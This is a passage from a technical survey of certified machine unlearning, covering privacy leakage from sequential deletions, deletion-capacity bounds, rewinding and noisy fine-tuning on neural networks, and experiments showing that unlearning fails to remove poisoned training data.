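| 8 | 0.91 | 0.81–1.00 |

With eight requests, the leakage was 3.1 times the certified level. An attacker who accepts false alarms in 5% of cases would detect the user 23% of the time, compared with at most 9% under the certificate. An attacker who could only query the model's loss on the user's images did as well as one who could read its parameters. But for an ordinary writer with 101 images, measured leakage stayed below 0.15 even with eight requests, because real images have much smaller gradients than the proof allows for.

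With eight requests of 2 records each, the operator sets the noise to hide one request at a time, but the final model still carries traces of all 16 records. Each update shrinks the earlier traces by only about 9%, so the total can be up to 5.8 times what the noise is meant to hide. As the number of equal-sized requests grows, this factor approaches 1/(1 − c^K), which is 10.6 for 5 steps per update and 1.6 for 51.

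An operator can easily put one person's records into a single request, but links between different people are harder to handle, because the guarantee assumes that nobody's request depends on whether somebody else took part. If Bob asks for deletion only because Alice did, a run without Alice's data should not include Bob's request either. In the extreme case, the list of requests alone reveals that Alice took part, and no amount of noise in the model can hide it. Benarroch and colleagues tell operators to merge such requests or certify them jointly, but an operator often won't know that two people are friends or read the same news story. The guarantee also excludes requests made in response to released models, and it assumes the operator withdraws each old release and nobody has kept a copy.

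### Strong unlearning or a weaker promise

CoSU meets Neel and colleagues' conditions on error and computation for strong unlearning. It takes a fixed number of steps, and its expected excess risk has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of requests, provided that the size of the groups and the strictness of their guarantees are also bounded. Its indistinguishability requirement differs from theirs.

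The counterfactual promise seems sufficient for someone who leaves independently of everyone else. Bob wants the model to look as if he had never taken part, and he does not care whether the comparison run once contained Alice's data. The promise also protects everyone equally. If an operator does not update a differentially private model after deletions, the thousandth person to leave gets as much protection as the first relative to the counterfactual reference, but less relative to retraining.

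But that example also shows how little the new definition can require. Suppose an operator publishes the average of 5,000 zeros and 5,000 ones with enough noise to hide any single record. All the people with ones then leave, each for their own reasons. The operator does nothing and keeps publishing a number near 0.5, although the average of the remaining data is 0. Every deletion has a valid certificate, since no single record would have changed the average noticeably, yet the published number reflects the 5,000 deleted records as a group. The retraining reference rules this out. Under the counterfactual reference, only the separate accuracy condition rules it out, because it requires the model to follow the remaining data. CoSU satisfies that condition in principle, but with a bound as loose as the one for FEMNIST, the condition rules out very little.

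The counterfactual guarantee is therefore weaker for the deleted data as a whole, by an amount that depends on the number of steps. For equal-sized requests, the noise that certifies each group at ε = 0.5 in the FEMNIST experiment would protect all deleted groups together at roughly ε = 7 with 5 steps per request, and at about ε = 0.8 with 51. This joint guarantee is relative to a run that trains without any of the deleted groups and then takes some extra noisy steps on the remaining data, which is effectively retraining. An operator who can run 51 steps per request could certify all requests together at the original ε = 0.5 with about 1.6 times the noise, and would no longer have to guess which requests are related.

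## How much accuracy and computation unlearning must cost

The guarantees for perturbed gradient descent and its competitors are upper bounds. They show how well one algorithm does, but not whether a better one is possible. Researchers have proved limits mainly for a simpler problem, in which the operator trains once on n records and then deletes a batch of up to m records in a single request. This problem is simpler because the update starts from a freshly trained model, with no errors from earlier requests, and the operator releases only one updated model. Any algorithm for sequences can also delete a batch by taking its records one at a time, so whatever is impossible for a batch is also impossible for a sequence.

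### Deletion capacity

Sekhari and colleagues measure accuracy on new data instead of the remaining training data. Write F(w) for the expected loss of parameters w on a new record and F\* for its lowest value. The deletion capacity is the largest m for which

E[ max F(w̃_U) − F\* ] ≤ 0.01,

where w̃_U is the model released after deleting the set U, and the maximum runs over all sets of at most m records. The requests may therefore be the most damaging ones for the dataset at hand.

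Such requests can worsen predictions on new data even if the operator handles them perfectly. Suppose the data are 10,000 coin flips, half of them ones, and the loss for predicting w when the flip is z is (w − z)². The best prediction for new flips is 0.5. If 1,000 people with ones delete their records, the average of the remaining records is 4,000/9,000 ≈ 0.444. This average has zero excess risk on the remaining data, so it has no error by the standard of strong unlearning, but its excess risk on new flips is 0.0031. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some losses the capacity is at most a fixed fraction of n, even if the operator can use all the remaining data.

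An operator with a differentially private model can leave it unchanged after m deletion requests, provided that the noise hides all m deleted records at once. This requires noise of order m/(εn) per parameter, so the noise vector has length of order √d · m/(εn). This length stays below a constant only if m is at most of order εn/√d.

Sekhari and colleagues' own method stores the Hessian of the full loss during training, which takes d² numbers. To delete a batch, it subtracts the deleted records' share of the Hessian, takes one Newton step and adds noise. The model after the step is within a distance of order (m/n)² of the retrained model, so the noise vector only needs a length of order √d · (m/n)²/ε. The capacity rises to the order of n√ε/d^(1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an operator with a million records, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1 can delete 100,000 records this way, compared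 with 10,000 through differential privacy. The update doesn't need the remaining data, and its running time, of order md² + d^2.38, doesn't depend on n.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, determined how far the private route goes. For an allowed excess risk of α, the capacity is of order

nεα/√(d log(1/δ))

for convex losses, and of the same order with √α in place of α for strongly convex ones. With n = 1,000,000, d = 100, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and α = 0.01, this gives about 300 and 3,000 records, leaving out constants. The proof of the limit uses a linear loss to show that hiding m records really does require about m times the error of hiding one.

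The limit holds for algorithms that ignore which records are being deleted. Huang and Canonne state it too broadly, for every algorithm that stores only the model, even one that sees the deleted records. For their linear loss on a unit ball, the best parameter vector has length 1 and points in the direction of the records' sum. An operator could shorten this vector very slightly, by an amount that encodes the sum's length, with almost no effect on the loss. The model would then contain the whole sum, so the operator could subtract deleted records exactly in any number of dimensions.

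### The best possible accuracy

*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, by Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), nearly settles how accurate batch unlearning can be. Here μ is the strong convexity constant, since m is the number of deleted records. For losses that are also L-Lipschitz and M-smooth, the lowest achievable excess risk on new data is of order

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

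The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant for estimating a mean in the unit ball. For other losses they differ by at most the condition number, M/μ. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, which exists even without deletions. Retraining achieves 1/n + (m/n)², the same rate without the exponential factor.

The (m/n)² term comes from the worst-case choice of deletion requests. Deleting m records can move the optimum by a distance of order m/n, and the loss rises with the square of that distance. If the deleted records were chosen at random, the remaining records would still be a fair sample, and retraining on them would have an excess risk of order 1/(n − m). Most of the unavoidable excess risk therefore comes from learning on a skewed sample, which affects retraining too.

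The table compares the rates for n = 10,000, d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0, ignoring constants. Bounds of 1 or more guarantee nothing useful. The Newton row uses a sharper analysis by Regehr and colleagues, who replaced a term of order m/n in Sekhari and colleagues' original bound with 1/n + (m/n)² and squared the noise term.

| Method | 10 deletions | 100 deletions | 1,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
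| Differential privacy, no update | 0.010 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Newton step plus noise | 0.00010 | 0.00030 | 1.0 |
| Retraining | 0.00010 | 0.00020 | 0.010 |
| Best possible | 0.00010 | 0.00020 | 0.0099 |

Up to about √n = 100 deletions, the sampling error is at least as large as the error added by deletion. Beyond that, the error added by deletion is larger, but retraining remains within 2% of the best possible rate.

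### Releasing a model near the old one

Beating retraining requires using information from the deleted records. Regehr and colleagues' core-swap algorithm does this in three steps:

1. Compute the optimum for all the data, including the deleted records, and the optimum for the remaining data.
2. With probability 1 − η, release a random point from a small ball of radius τ around the first optimum.
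3. Otherwise, release a random point from a larger ball of radius τ + r around the second.

The distance r is the furthest that deleting m records can move the optimum, plus an allowance for numerical error. In the reference run the deleted records were never present, so both balls have the same centre, the optimum for the remaining data. The larger ball is just big enough to contain the small ball around any possible old optimum. A release near the old optimum can therefore also occur in the reference run, though rarely. The two runs' densities differ only inside the small balls, by a factor of

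1 + (1/η − 1)((τ + r)/τ)^d.

The algorithm sets τ to the smaller of r and 2r·e^(−ε/(d+2)), then sets η to make this factor exactly e^ε, so no δ is needed.

In the coin example, deleting 1,000 of 10,000 values between 0 and 1 moves the average by at most r = 0.1. For ε = 6, the formulas give τ ≈ 0.027 and η ≈ 0.012. In almost 99% of runs, the operator releases a number within 0.027 of 0.5, which is the average with the deleted values still included. The expected excess risk on new flips is about 0.00034, a ninth of the 0.0031 that results from retraining.

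The guarantee at this level is weak, because the reference run produces a number that close to 0.5 only 0.25% of the time. Someone who knows the remaining data and sees such a number therefore has strong evidence that the operator once held more ones. At ε = 1, the algorithm has to add so much noise that its excess risk is 0.010, more than three times that of retraining.

More parameters make it harder to beat retraining. For the two runs to be indistinguishable, the small ball must fill roughly e^(−ε) of the larger one. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the small ball's radius shrinks only by a factor of about e^(−ε/d). Retraining therefore stays optimal, up to a constant factor, until ε is of the order of d. With 100 parameters, the factor e^(−2ε/(d+2)) is still 0.98 at ε = 1 and 0.82 at ε = 10. Reducing the error from 1,000 deletions to the level of the sampling error would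 require an ε of about 235. Even with 10 parameters, it would require an ε of about 28, which allows the probability of an outcome to differ between the two runs by a factor of about a trillion. Retraining is therefore as accurate as unlearning can be under any guarantee that protects people in practice, apart from constant factors and possibly the condition number.

Core-swap also saves no computation, because it uses both the old optimum and the optimum for the remaining data, which requires retraining to find. With projected gradient descent, retraining takes a number of passes through the data proportional to M/μ times a logarithm.

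### Why no algorithm can do better

The lower-bound proof uses datasets that differ only in the records people delete. Suppose each record is an unknown vector v with probability m/(5n) and zero otherwise, so the mean is (m/(5n))·v. About m/5 records are nonzero, and the chance that more than m are nonzero is at most 2^(−m). A request for m deletions can therefore remove all the nonzero records, leaving n − m zeros regardless of v.

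An accurate algorithm has to release a model near (m/(5n))·v with probability at least 3/4. But for every v the released model must also be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the same reference, the model trained on zeros alone. The reference run therefore has to land near each possible mean with probability at least about

e^(−ε) · (3/4 − δ − 2^(−m)).

Regehr and colleagues choose vectors v far enough apart that these regions don't overlap. The number of such vectors grows exponentially with d. The reference run must also be accurate, so its output has to be close to zero, the true mean of all-zero records, almost all the time. It can do this and still reach so many distant regions only if the permitted error is at least of the order in the formula.

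Allowing a positive δ doesn't help, because it only reduces the 3/4 in the expression above, and any δ up to 1/5 changes the bound by at most a constant. Under differential privacy, by contrast, a small positive δ lowers the error added by deletion from order d²m²/(ε²n²) to order dm² log(1/δ)/(ε²n²), a large reduction when there are many parameters.

The 2 in d + 2 comes from requiring accuracy in the reference run. Earlier definitions, including that of Sekhari and colleagues, require accuracy only after a deletion request, which makes the best exponent −2ε/d. The algorithm that reaches it checks the size of the dataset and deliberately releases a noisier model when records are missing but nobody has made a request. Regehr and colleagues object that this goes against the spirit of unlearning and prefer the stricter definition. The two exponents are close for models with many parameters.

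### When updating is cheaper than retraining

If retraining is already about as accurate as possible, the remaining reason to use another method is to save computation. Allouah and colleagues analyse a batch version of perturbed gradient descent that starts from the old optimum. They pair Sekhari and colleagues' capacity with a computational deletion capacity, the largest number of records that an operator can delete within a given running time. An operator can easily maximize either measure alone, the first by retraining and the second by publishing a model that ignores the data.

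Their method can delete on the order of n√α records with an excess risk of α, in any number of dimensions. This result answered a question that Sekhari and colleagues left open and matches a known lower bound from robust statistics. The factor d^(1/4) therefore comes from stopping after one Newton step and isn't inherent to unlearning.

For a strongly convex and smooth loss, training takes time of order

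nd · log(dD²/(αε)),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum. An update that deletes m records takes time of order

nd · log(1 + (d/(αε))·(Lm/n)²).

With d = 100, α = 0.01, ε = 1, L = 1 and D = 10, the logarithm for training is 13.8. For an update, it is 0.69 after deleting 1% of the records and 4.6 after deleting 10%. Ignoring constants, these updates take 5% and 33% of the training time. Perturbed gradient descent achieves the same kind of logarithmic saving for single deletions.

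The original paper by Allouah and colleagues had an error in the step from training data to new data. Regehr and colleagues point out that the proof treats the slope of the population risk as zero at the optimum for the training data, where it generally isn't. Their own proof gives the warm start the same rate as retraining, 1/n + (m/n)², plus terms for optimization error and noise. Allouah and colleagues have since published a correction with larger constants, so the capacity of n√α still holds. The correction also exempts a shared regularization term from the Lipschitz condition, which makes the assumptions consistent, since no loss can be both strongly convex and Lipschitz on an unbounded space.

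Outliers can make updating slower than retraining if the loss isn't Lipschitz, so Allouah and colleagues suggest training with a robust version of gradient descent. For each parameter, it discards the m largest and m smallest gradient values among the records and averages the rest. Outliers then can't pull the model far before they're deleted, and the update time depends on how well a model can fit the remaining data. In a linear regression on 1,000 synthetic records, the ordinary method could take ten times as long to unlearn shifted labels. The operator has to choose m before training, without knowing how many records people will delete, and the proof covers at most a third of the dataset.

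*When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast any method in a broad class can unlearn. It counts steps, each using the gradient of one randomly drawn record. For a target excess risk e, it divides the number of steps the best unlearning method needs on the hardest strongly convex, Lipschitz loss by the number the best retraining method needs. The unlearning methods start from the exact optimum from before the deletion and may not use the deleted records.

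The paper finds three regimes. If the deleted share of the data is small enough, adding noise to the old model is sufficient. In a middle regime, updating takes fewer steps than retraining, and the paper's bound on the ratio of the two is proportional to the square of the deleted share. When the operator demands high accuracy or strong indistinguishability, no method in the class does substantially better than retraining. This was the first lower bound on the computation needed for unlearning.

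The algorithm for the middle regime adds noise before the gradient steps, not after. If a fraction a of the records is deleted, the noise has standard deviation κaL/μ per parameter, where κ = √(2 log(1.25/δ))/ε. The noise hides the old optimum, and the later steps can't bring back the deleted records' influence because they use only the remaining data.

Standard rates for stochastic gradient descent give a rough idea of where the regimes lie. The noise puts the model at a distance of about √d · κaL/μ from the optimum. Starting from there takes on the order of d(κaL/(μe))²L² steps, while retraining takes on the order of L²/(μe), so the ratio is about

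dκ²a² · L²/(μe).

Suppose d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and the target e is a tenth of L²/(8μ), the excess risk that a model with all parameters at zero achieves. If one record in 10,000 is deleted, adding noise alone meets the target. If one in 1,000 is deleted, the update takes about a fifth as many steps as retraining. If one in 100 is deleted, the update takes an estimated 19 times as many steps as retraining, so the operator should retrain.

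The lower bound of Van Waerebeke and colleagues assumes that the unlearning method can't use the deleted records. It therefore doesn't apply to Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step, which uses those records and a stored Hessian but not the remaining data. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) studies gradient methods that may use the deleted records too.

### Retraining less often

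Ullah and colleagues reduce computation by making retraining rare. Their method depends on total variation stability. A training algorithm is ρ-stable in this sense if changing one record changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most ρ. In principle, the operator can keep the old model after a deletion with probability at least 1 − ρ and still match exactly the distribution of models that retraining would produce.

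Suppose training produces model A or model B with probability 0.5 each, and without the deleted record the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.4. To handle the deletion, an operator who holds A keeps it, and one who holds B switches to A with probability 0.2. The operator then holds A with probability 0.5 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.6, which matches retraining without the record, and the model changes in only 10% of cases.

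Stability requires noise or small random batches during training, and both reduce accuracy. For smooth convex losses, Ullah and colleagues prove an excess risk on the training data of order

min{ 1/√(ρn), (√d/(ρn))^(4/5) },

while the operator retrains after only a share ρ of the requests on average. With n = 1,000,000 and d = 100, retraining once every 100 requests gives an error of about 0.004, leaving out constants. Retraining once every 1,000 requests gives 0.025. Each tenfold saving in computation thus raises the error by a factor of about six.

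These figures hold at every point in a sequence of any length, with ε = 0 and without strong convexity. The guarantee also covers the stored intermediate results. But the running time is random, and an unlucky request takes as long as full training. Perturbed gradient descent has a predictable running time, but its guarantee is approximate. Ullah and colleagues calculate that, for equal running time, perturbed gradient descent is more accurate than their method only when ε is so large that the guarantee is very weak. But their method reuses random choices from training, so deletion requests made in response to released models can break its guarantee, as they can with SISA.

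The method's excess risk on new data is of order 1/√n + (√d/(ρn))^(2/3), according to *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023), a follow-up that improves on this rate. Nobody has shown how often exact unlearning must retrain in general. Ullah and colleagues call their lower bounds preliminary, and the bounds apply only to stable algorithms.

Exact unlearning can also require a lot of storage. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* cites a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2025) that exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires keeping the entire dataset. Under the paper's weaker definition of unlearning, an algorithm that learns from a small, carefully selected part of the data can delete records exactly while storing far less.

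### From one batch to a long sequence

The accuracy limit also applies to sequences of deletion requests. Suppose an algorithm meets the single-release guarantee after requests that delete m records in total. Its last release is then also a valid response to a batch of m deletions, so in the worst case its excess risk on new data is at least of order 1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)). With 10,000 records, the error from deletion equals the sampling error after about 100 deletions and is 100 times the sampling error after 1,000.

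This is consistent with strong unlearning, whose error can stay constant while the current data become a worse and worse sample. An operator who promises users stable accuracy needs a limit on total deletions, or enough new records to replace the deleted ones.

For strongly convex losses, handling requests one at a time doesn't make this limit worse. Retraining after every request achieves 1/n + (m/n)², and so does perturbed gradient descent once its release noise is small enough. Both minimize the loss on the remaining data, so their accuracy depends on which records were deleted, not on how many requests were used to delete them.

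The number of requests does matter for other methods. Huang and Canonne show that if an algorithm stores only the model and leaves it unchanged when there is nothing to delete, its guarantee weakens from ε to kε after k successive requests. Ten requests at ε = 0.1 give ε = 1, and δ grows about sixteenfold. Repeating core-swap would be worse. Each release would probably lie near the optimum for the original data, so an observer could average the releases to find that optimum. The operator would also have to keep the old optimum or the deleted records for as long as the service runs.

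Much less is known about how much computation a long sequence of deletions requires. Van Waerebeke and colleagues' lower bound covers one request that starts from an exact optimum, so it doesn't rule out preparing data structures during training and spreading that computation over thousands of requests. It also can't be true in general that every update needs a pass through the data, since deleting a point from a stored average takes only d operations.

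Regehr and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can reach the best possible accuracy without a pass over the remaining data. Their sharper analysis of the Newton step gives a partial answer. If the Hessian changes smoothly, the noise term stays below (m/n)² as long as m is at most of order nε/√(d log(1/δ)). One Newton step then matches the accuracy of retraining, up to the condition number, without that pass. With n = 1,000,000, d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this covers batches of up to about 30,000 records, ignoring constants. Sekhari and colleagues leave sequences of requests to future work.

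Allouah and colleagues raise the broader open problem of how many records an operator can delete when accuracy, computation and ε are all fixed. Each known limit leaves out at least one of these three. The limits also assume strong convexity or something close to it, and Regehr and colleagues list non-convex losses among the open problems.

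## Perturbed gradient descent on neural networks

The proof that perturbed gradient descent has bounded error relies on two properties of strongly convex losses. A deletion moves the single optimum only slightly, and every gradient step brings the model closer to it. The loss of a neural network generally has neither property.

A model with one parameter shows what can go wrong. Suppose that its average loss is

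F(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 − tθ,

where t is a small number that depends on the data. This loss has valleys near θ = 1 and θ = −1, with a hump between them. If t = 0.001, training that starts at 0 ends in the valley near 1. Now suppose that deleting one record changes t to −0.001. Retraining from 0 ends near −1, but perturbed gradient descent starts near 1, where the gradient is almost zero, and stays there however many steps it takes. Its loss is only 0.002 higher, so the model remains accurate. But the release noise has to hide a distance of 2, and without noise the sign of θ reveals the deleted record.

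Gradient steps can also push two runs apart. A step multiplies the distance between them by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature. At the top of the hump h is −1, so with a step size of 0.1, each step there increases the distance by 10%. Runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end in different valleys, 100 times as far apart as they started.

For these reasons, Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, consider it impossible to extend the proof beyond strongly convex losses. They add that virtually all unlearning papers still use the method's noiseless version, known as fine-tuning, as a baseline. That baseline can be weak. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compare methods for making an image classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on the other nine, the network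 still recognized 53% of the deleted training images, whereas a retrained network recognized none.

### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan's alternative for networks is the rewinding method described earlier for convex losses. The operator repeats the last K of the T training steps on the remaining data, starting from a saved checkpoint, and then adds Gaussian noise. An operator who trained with plain gradient descent but saved no checkpoint can undo the last steps by solving θ_old = θ_new + η∇F(θ_old) for θ_old. In tests, this worked well for up to about half of the training steps, but the errors compounded beyond that.

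The proof assumes that each record's loss is M-smooth and has gradients no longer than G, but not that it is convex. As in the convex case, the k deleted records push the original run and a run without them apart by at most 2ηGk/n per step before the checkpoint. But each step can now also stretch the existing gap by a factor of 1 + ηM. After the checkpoint both runs use the same data, so only the stretching continues. Apart from a small correction, the final distance is at most

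(2Gk/(Mn)) · [(1 + ηM)^T − (1 + ηM)^K].

This bound is zero if K = T, because the operator then retrains from the beginning. Otherwise it depends heavily on ηMT. For example, with G = M = 1, T = 100 and one deleted record out of 10,000, repeating half of the training at η = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0002, and noise of about 0.001 per parameter is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At η = 0.1, the bound is 2.7 after repeating half of the training and still 0.25 after repeating 99 of the 100 steps. However, the smaller step size means very little training, since 100 such steps remove only 63% of the initial error even in a direction with the maximum curvature M. The guarantee is therefore useful only for brief training or enormous datasets.

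The accuracy guarantee is also weaker than for convex losses. It limits the average squared gradient along the way to order 1/T + k/n when k is small, but the gradient can be small in a poor valley too. Mu and Klabjan can bound the excess risk if the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

½‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ μ(F(θ) − min F),

which rules out poor valleys but allows many equally good optima. Very large networks satisfy it near their initial parameters. The bound still contains a noise term proportional to √d · σ, and σ depends on the same exponentials as before.

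As in the convex case, the noise has to grow with the total number of deleted records if K stays fixed. Rewinding further can offset this, but only until the operator is retraining from scratch. In the example with η = 0.01, keeping the noise at its initial level requires rewinding 50 steps at the first request, 96 at the tenth and all 100 at the hundredth. The checkpoint is also a hidden state, because it was trained on all the records deleted since.

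Mu and Klabjan tested the method on requests to delete all of a user's data, removing 1% to 2% of the dataset. A small network predicted from intake data whether intensive-care patients would stay in hospital more than a week. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, classified the faces of 100 celebrities as male or female. The main comparison fixes σ at 0.01 instead of fixing ε, so the strength of the guarantee differs between methods.

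On the deleted patients in the hospital data, every version of rewinding scored within 0.001 of retraining, but so did the original model, so this test is not very informative. The table gives the results for the face data. The attack compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning to distinguish deleted people from people who were never in the training data. All figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

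| Method | Deleted faces | Test images | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.999 | 0.984 | – |
| Fine-tuning, no noise | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.850 |
| Rewinding 7–10% of training | 0.924 | 0.948 | 0.772 |
| Rewinding 36–37% | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.678 |
| Rewinding 74% | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.721 |
| Retraining, no noise | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.810 |

The goal is to match retraining, although Mu and Klabjan treat lower values in the first and last columns as better. Rewinding scores lower than retraining on the deleted faces, probably because the noise harms all predictions, as the drop on test images suggests. Under this attack, rewinding by 7–10% comes about as close to retraining as fine-tuning does, and rewinding further moves the result farther away. Under a simpler attack that uses only the final model, rewinding comes closer than fine-tuning, with values of 0.52 to 0.56, compared with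 0.60 for fine-tuning and 0.50 for retraining. Rewinding is also easy to add to ordinary training. The method of Qiao and colleagues, which stores a vector for every record, took up to 88 times as long to train.

### Random batches

Networks usually train on random batches, as they did in Mu and Klabjan's experiments, but the theorem in *Rewind-to-Delete* covers only full gradients. In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan extend the rewinding proof to batches by having the two runs draw the same batches wherever possible, so that two batches differ only where one contains a deleted record. If the parameters stay in a bounded region, the average distance between the runs has the same exponential bound.

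A bound that holds only on average again requires more noise, here by a factor of 1/δ rather than 1/√δ. In the example with η = 0.01, the noise rises from 0.001 to about 100 per parameter, which would ruin any network. When descent starts from the trained model and uses batches, Mu and Klabjan prove a guarantee only for strongly convex losses.

They also compared the two approaches without noise. On the faces, descending hardly changed the ResNet-18, which suggests it was stuck at a stationary point, like the one-parameter model in its valley. On the hospital data, descending moved the network away from both the original and the retrained network, and predictions improved for all patients, including the deleted ones. Rewinding moved the hospital network towards the retrained one. On the faces, rewinding moved the network away from the original but not noticeably closer to the retrained one.

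### Clipping the gradients

Noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no assumptions about the loss because it limits the gradients directly. As Dolgova and Stich describe it, the operator first shortens the vector of trained parameters to length C₀ if it is longer. Each step is then

θ_new = θ_old − η(clip(g) + mθ_old) + Z.

Here g is a gradient on the remaining data, and clip(g) shortens it to length C₁ if it is longer than that. The term mθ_old, called weight decay, acts like a ridge penalty of strength m. Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Afterwards the operator can fine-tune normally, which doesn't weaken the guarantee because it uses only the remaining data.

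The unlearned model is compared with a retrained model that goes through the same noisy steps. In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan call this weaker than a comparison with retraining itself. It still protects the deleted records, since the retrained model never used them, but both models could be equally bad.

If weight decay is negligible, a short calculation gives the required noise. The two models start at most 2C₀ apart. Their clipped gradients may point in opposite directions, so T steps can widen the gap by up to 2ηC₁T. If every step's noise hides an equal share of the gap, keeping the Rényi divergence of order λ below ρ requires

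σ² ≥ 2λ(C₀ + ηC₁T)²/(ρT).

The right-hand side is smallest at T = C₀/(ηC₁), where it equals 8ληC₀C₁/ρ. Further steps don't reduce the noise below this level, unlike in Theorem 3.1 of *Descent-to-Delete*. A larger dataset doesn't help either, because n doesn't appear in the expression. Dolgova and Stich prove a version that includes weight decay and stress that the limit applies to this type of proof, not to every possible algorithm.

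For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, suitable values are λ = 24 and ρ = 0.5. The noise from all the steps then adds up to a vector about 20·√d·C₀ long, whatever the step size. One of Dolgova and Stich's test networks has 4.36 million parameters, which makes the noise vector about 41,000 times as long as the longest parameter vector the clipping allows. In their experiment with ViT-Tiny, a small transformer network, on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% once noisy fine-tuning began, and another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

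They also use a thought experiment to explain why such guarantees require so much computation. The guarantee covers every pair of starting models, including untrained ones. Suppose that T noisy steps from the trained model miss an accuracy target in 1% of runs. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the same steps from random parameters miss it in at most about 2.7% of runs. The T steps would therefore train a good model from scratch, so they can't be much faster than the fastest retraining. The argument is convincing for small ε, but it fails at ε = 5 because the upper bound on the failure rate from random parameters exceeds 100%.

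### Adding noise to one block at a time

Dolgova and Stich modify noisy fine-tuning by splitting the parameter space into B orthogonal blocks and applying the noisy steps to one block at a time while freezing the others. They then update the whole network with a final round of ordinary fine-tuning. Each block gets only 1/B of the permitted divergence, but C₀ and C₁ each shrink by a factor of √B, so σ stays the same. Each noisy step therefore adds a vector of typical length σ√(d/B) instead of σ√d. With four blocks, this halves the length.

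By the end, every parameter has received as much noise as in the original method. Any gain must come from adjusting one block while most others are still intact, and no theorem guarantees that this works.

The other change replaces C₀ with half the estimated distance between the original and the retrained model. The estimate comes from ten pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair used the same random seeds, but one trained without the deleted records. The largest distances suggest a cautious value. The certificate holds only if this value is high enough, and ten pairs are far too few to confirm that for δ = 10⁻⁵. Even if 10% of all pairs exceeded the chosen value, ten random pairs would all stay below it 35% of the time. If the estimate later proves too low, the operator can calculate a larger ε for the finished update without running it again.

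When Dolgova and Stich deleted a random 10% of MNIST or CIFAR-10, using blocks reduced the loss of accuracy during the noisy steps and improved the recovery afterwards. The number of blocks (two, four or ten) made little difference. On MNIST with the strictest guarantees, accuracy did not recover at all with noisy fine-tuning without blocks, even with the estimated distance.

In the test that deleted one CIFAR-10 class, the model produced by the block method classified none of the deleted images correctly. Its test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and the method took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. That time can't include estimating the distance, which requires 20 training runs of 46 minutes each, or more than 15 hours. An operator can spread those hours over many requests, but only if the requests resemble the deletions used for the estimate.

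The same comparison lists an uncertified method that also forgot the whole class but has 95% test accuracy. A classifier that never recognizes one of ten equally common classes can't exceed 90% on all test images, so the 95% probably excludes the deleted class and isn't comparable with the 86.1% for retraining.

### Strong unlearning without convexity

None of these methods achieves strong unlearning with a useful accuracy guarantee. Rewinding needs either more noise or more steps as deletions accumulate, and for general networks its theorem bounds the gradient but not the loss.

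Noisy fine-tuning in its original form comes surprisingly close to strong unlearning. Its guarantee holds for any starting model, so it also covers an update that starts from the result of the previous one. The thousandth request needs the same noise and number of steps as the first. As with perturbed gradient descent, the guarantee also holds when requests depend on earlier releases. But the method has no bound on the loss, and the collapse on CIFAR-10 shows that this matters in practice. Replacing C₀ with an estimated distance improves accuracy, but the guarantee then no longer holds for every starting model. Later updates start from models that have already been through noisy fine-tuning, and the training runs used for the estimate don't include such models.

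Other certified approaches also fall short. Langevin unlearning has a guarantee for non-convex losses, but Mu and Klabjan report that its inventors consider the guarantee too loose for practical use. Benarroch and colleagues mention an extension of Newton-type unlearning to successive deletions in deep networks, but it adds noise only to the final model and so gives no guarantee for individual requests.

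The definition fits networks poorly because it compares a model's loss with the lowest attainable loss. In general, there is no proof that training a network gets close to that minimum, so even exact retraining may not satisfy the definition. Mercuri and colleagues' version suits networks better because it compares the loss with that of the retrained model.

### Poisoned training data

Noisy gradient methods have no usable certificates for neural networks, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes tests of eight methods, including gradient descent on the remaining data with and without Gaussian noise added to the steps. The tests used two networks that are very small by today's standards, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the 355-million-parameter language model GPT-2, trained to classify film reviews.

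For the main test, the experimenters added a random noise pattern to each of 750 training images (1.5% of the total) to make them easy to trace, and kept a copy of every pattern. Training on these patterns changes the network slightly. To detect the change, they took the gradient of the loss with respect to each image's pixels and measured how closely it aligned with the stored pattern. If the network was not trained on the pattern, this score follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it was, the mean is higher. With a mean of 1, for example, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would detect about 9% of the patterns. The test needs only one trained network, whereas other powerful attacks need hundreds.

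Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. None of the eight methods removed the patterns from either network, although most did well against a standard membership inference attack. The experimenters also tested poisons that make a model misclassify particular inputs and poisons that reduce its overall accuracy. No method worked against every type of poison, and success depended on the task. *MUBox* (2025) likewise reports that success varied greatly with the type of attack in tests on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10.

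The failure of noisy gradient descent doesn't contradict any theorem, because the guarantees for convex losses don't cover these networks. But it casts doubt on studies that rely on ordinary membership inference attacks, including most of the comparisons with fine-tuning and rewinding.

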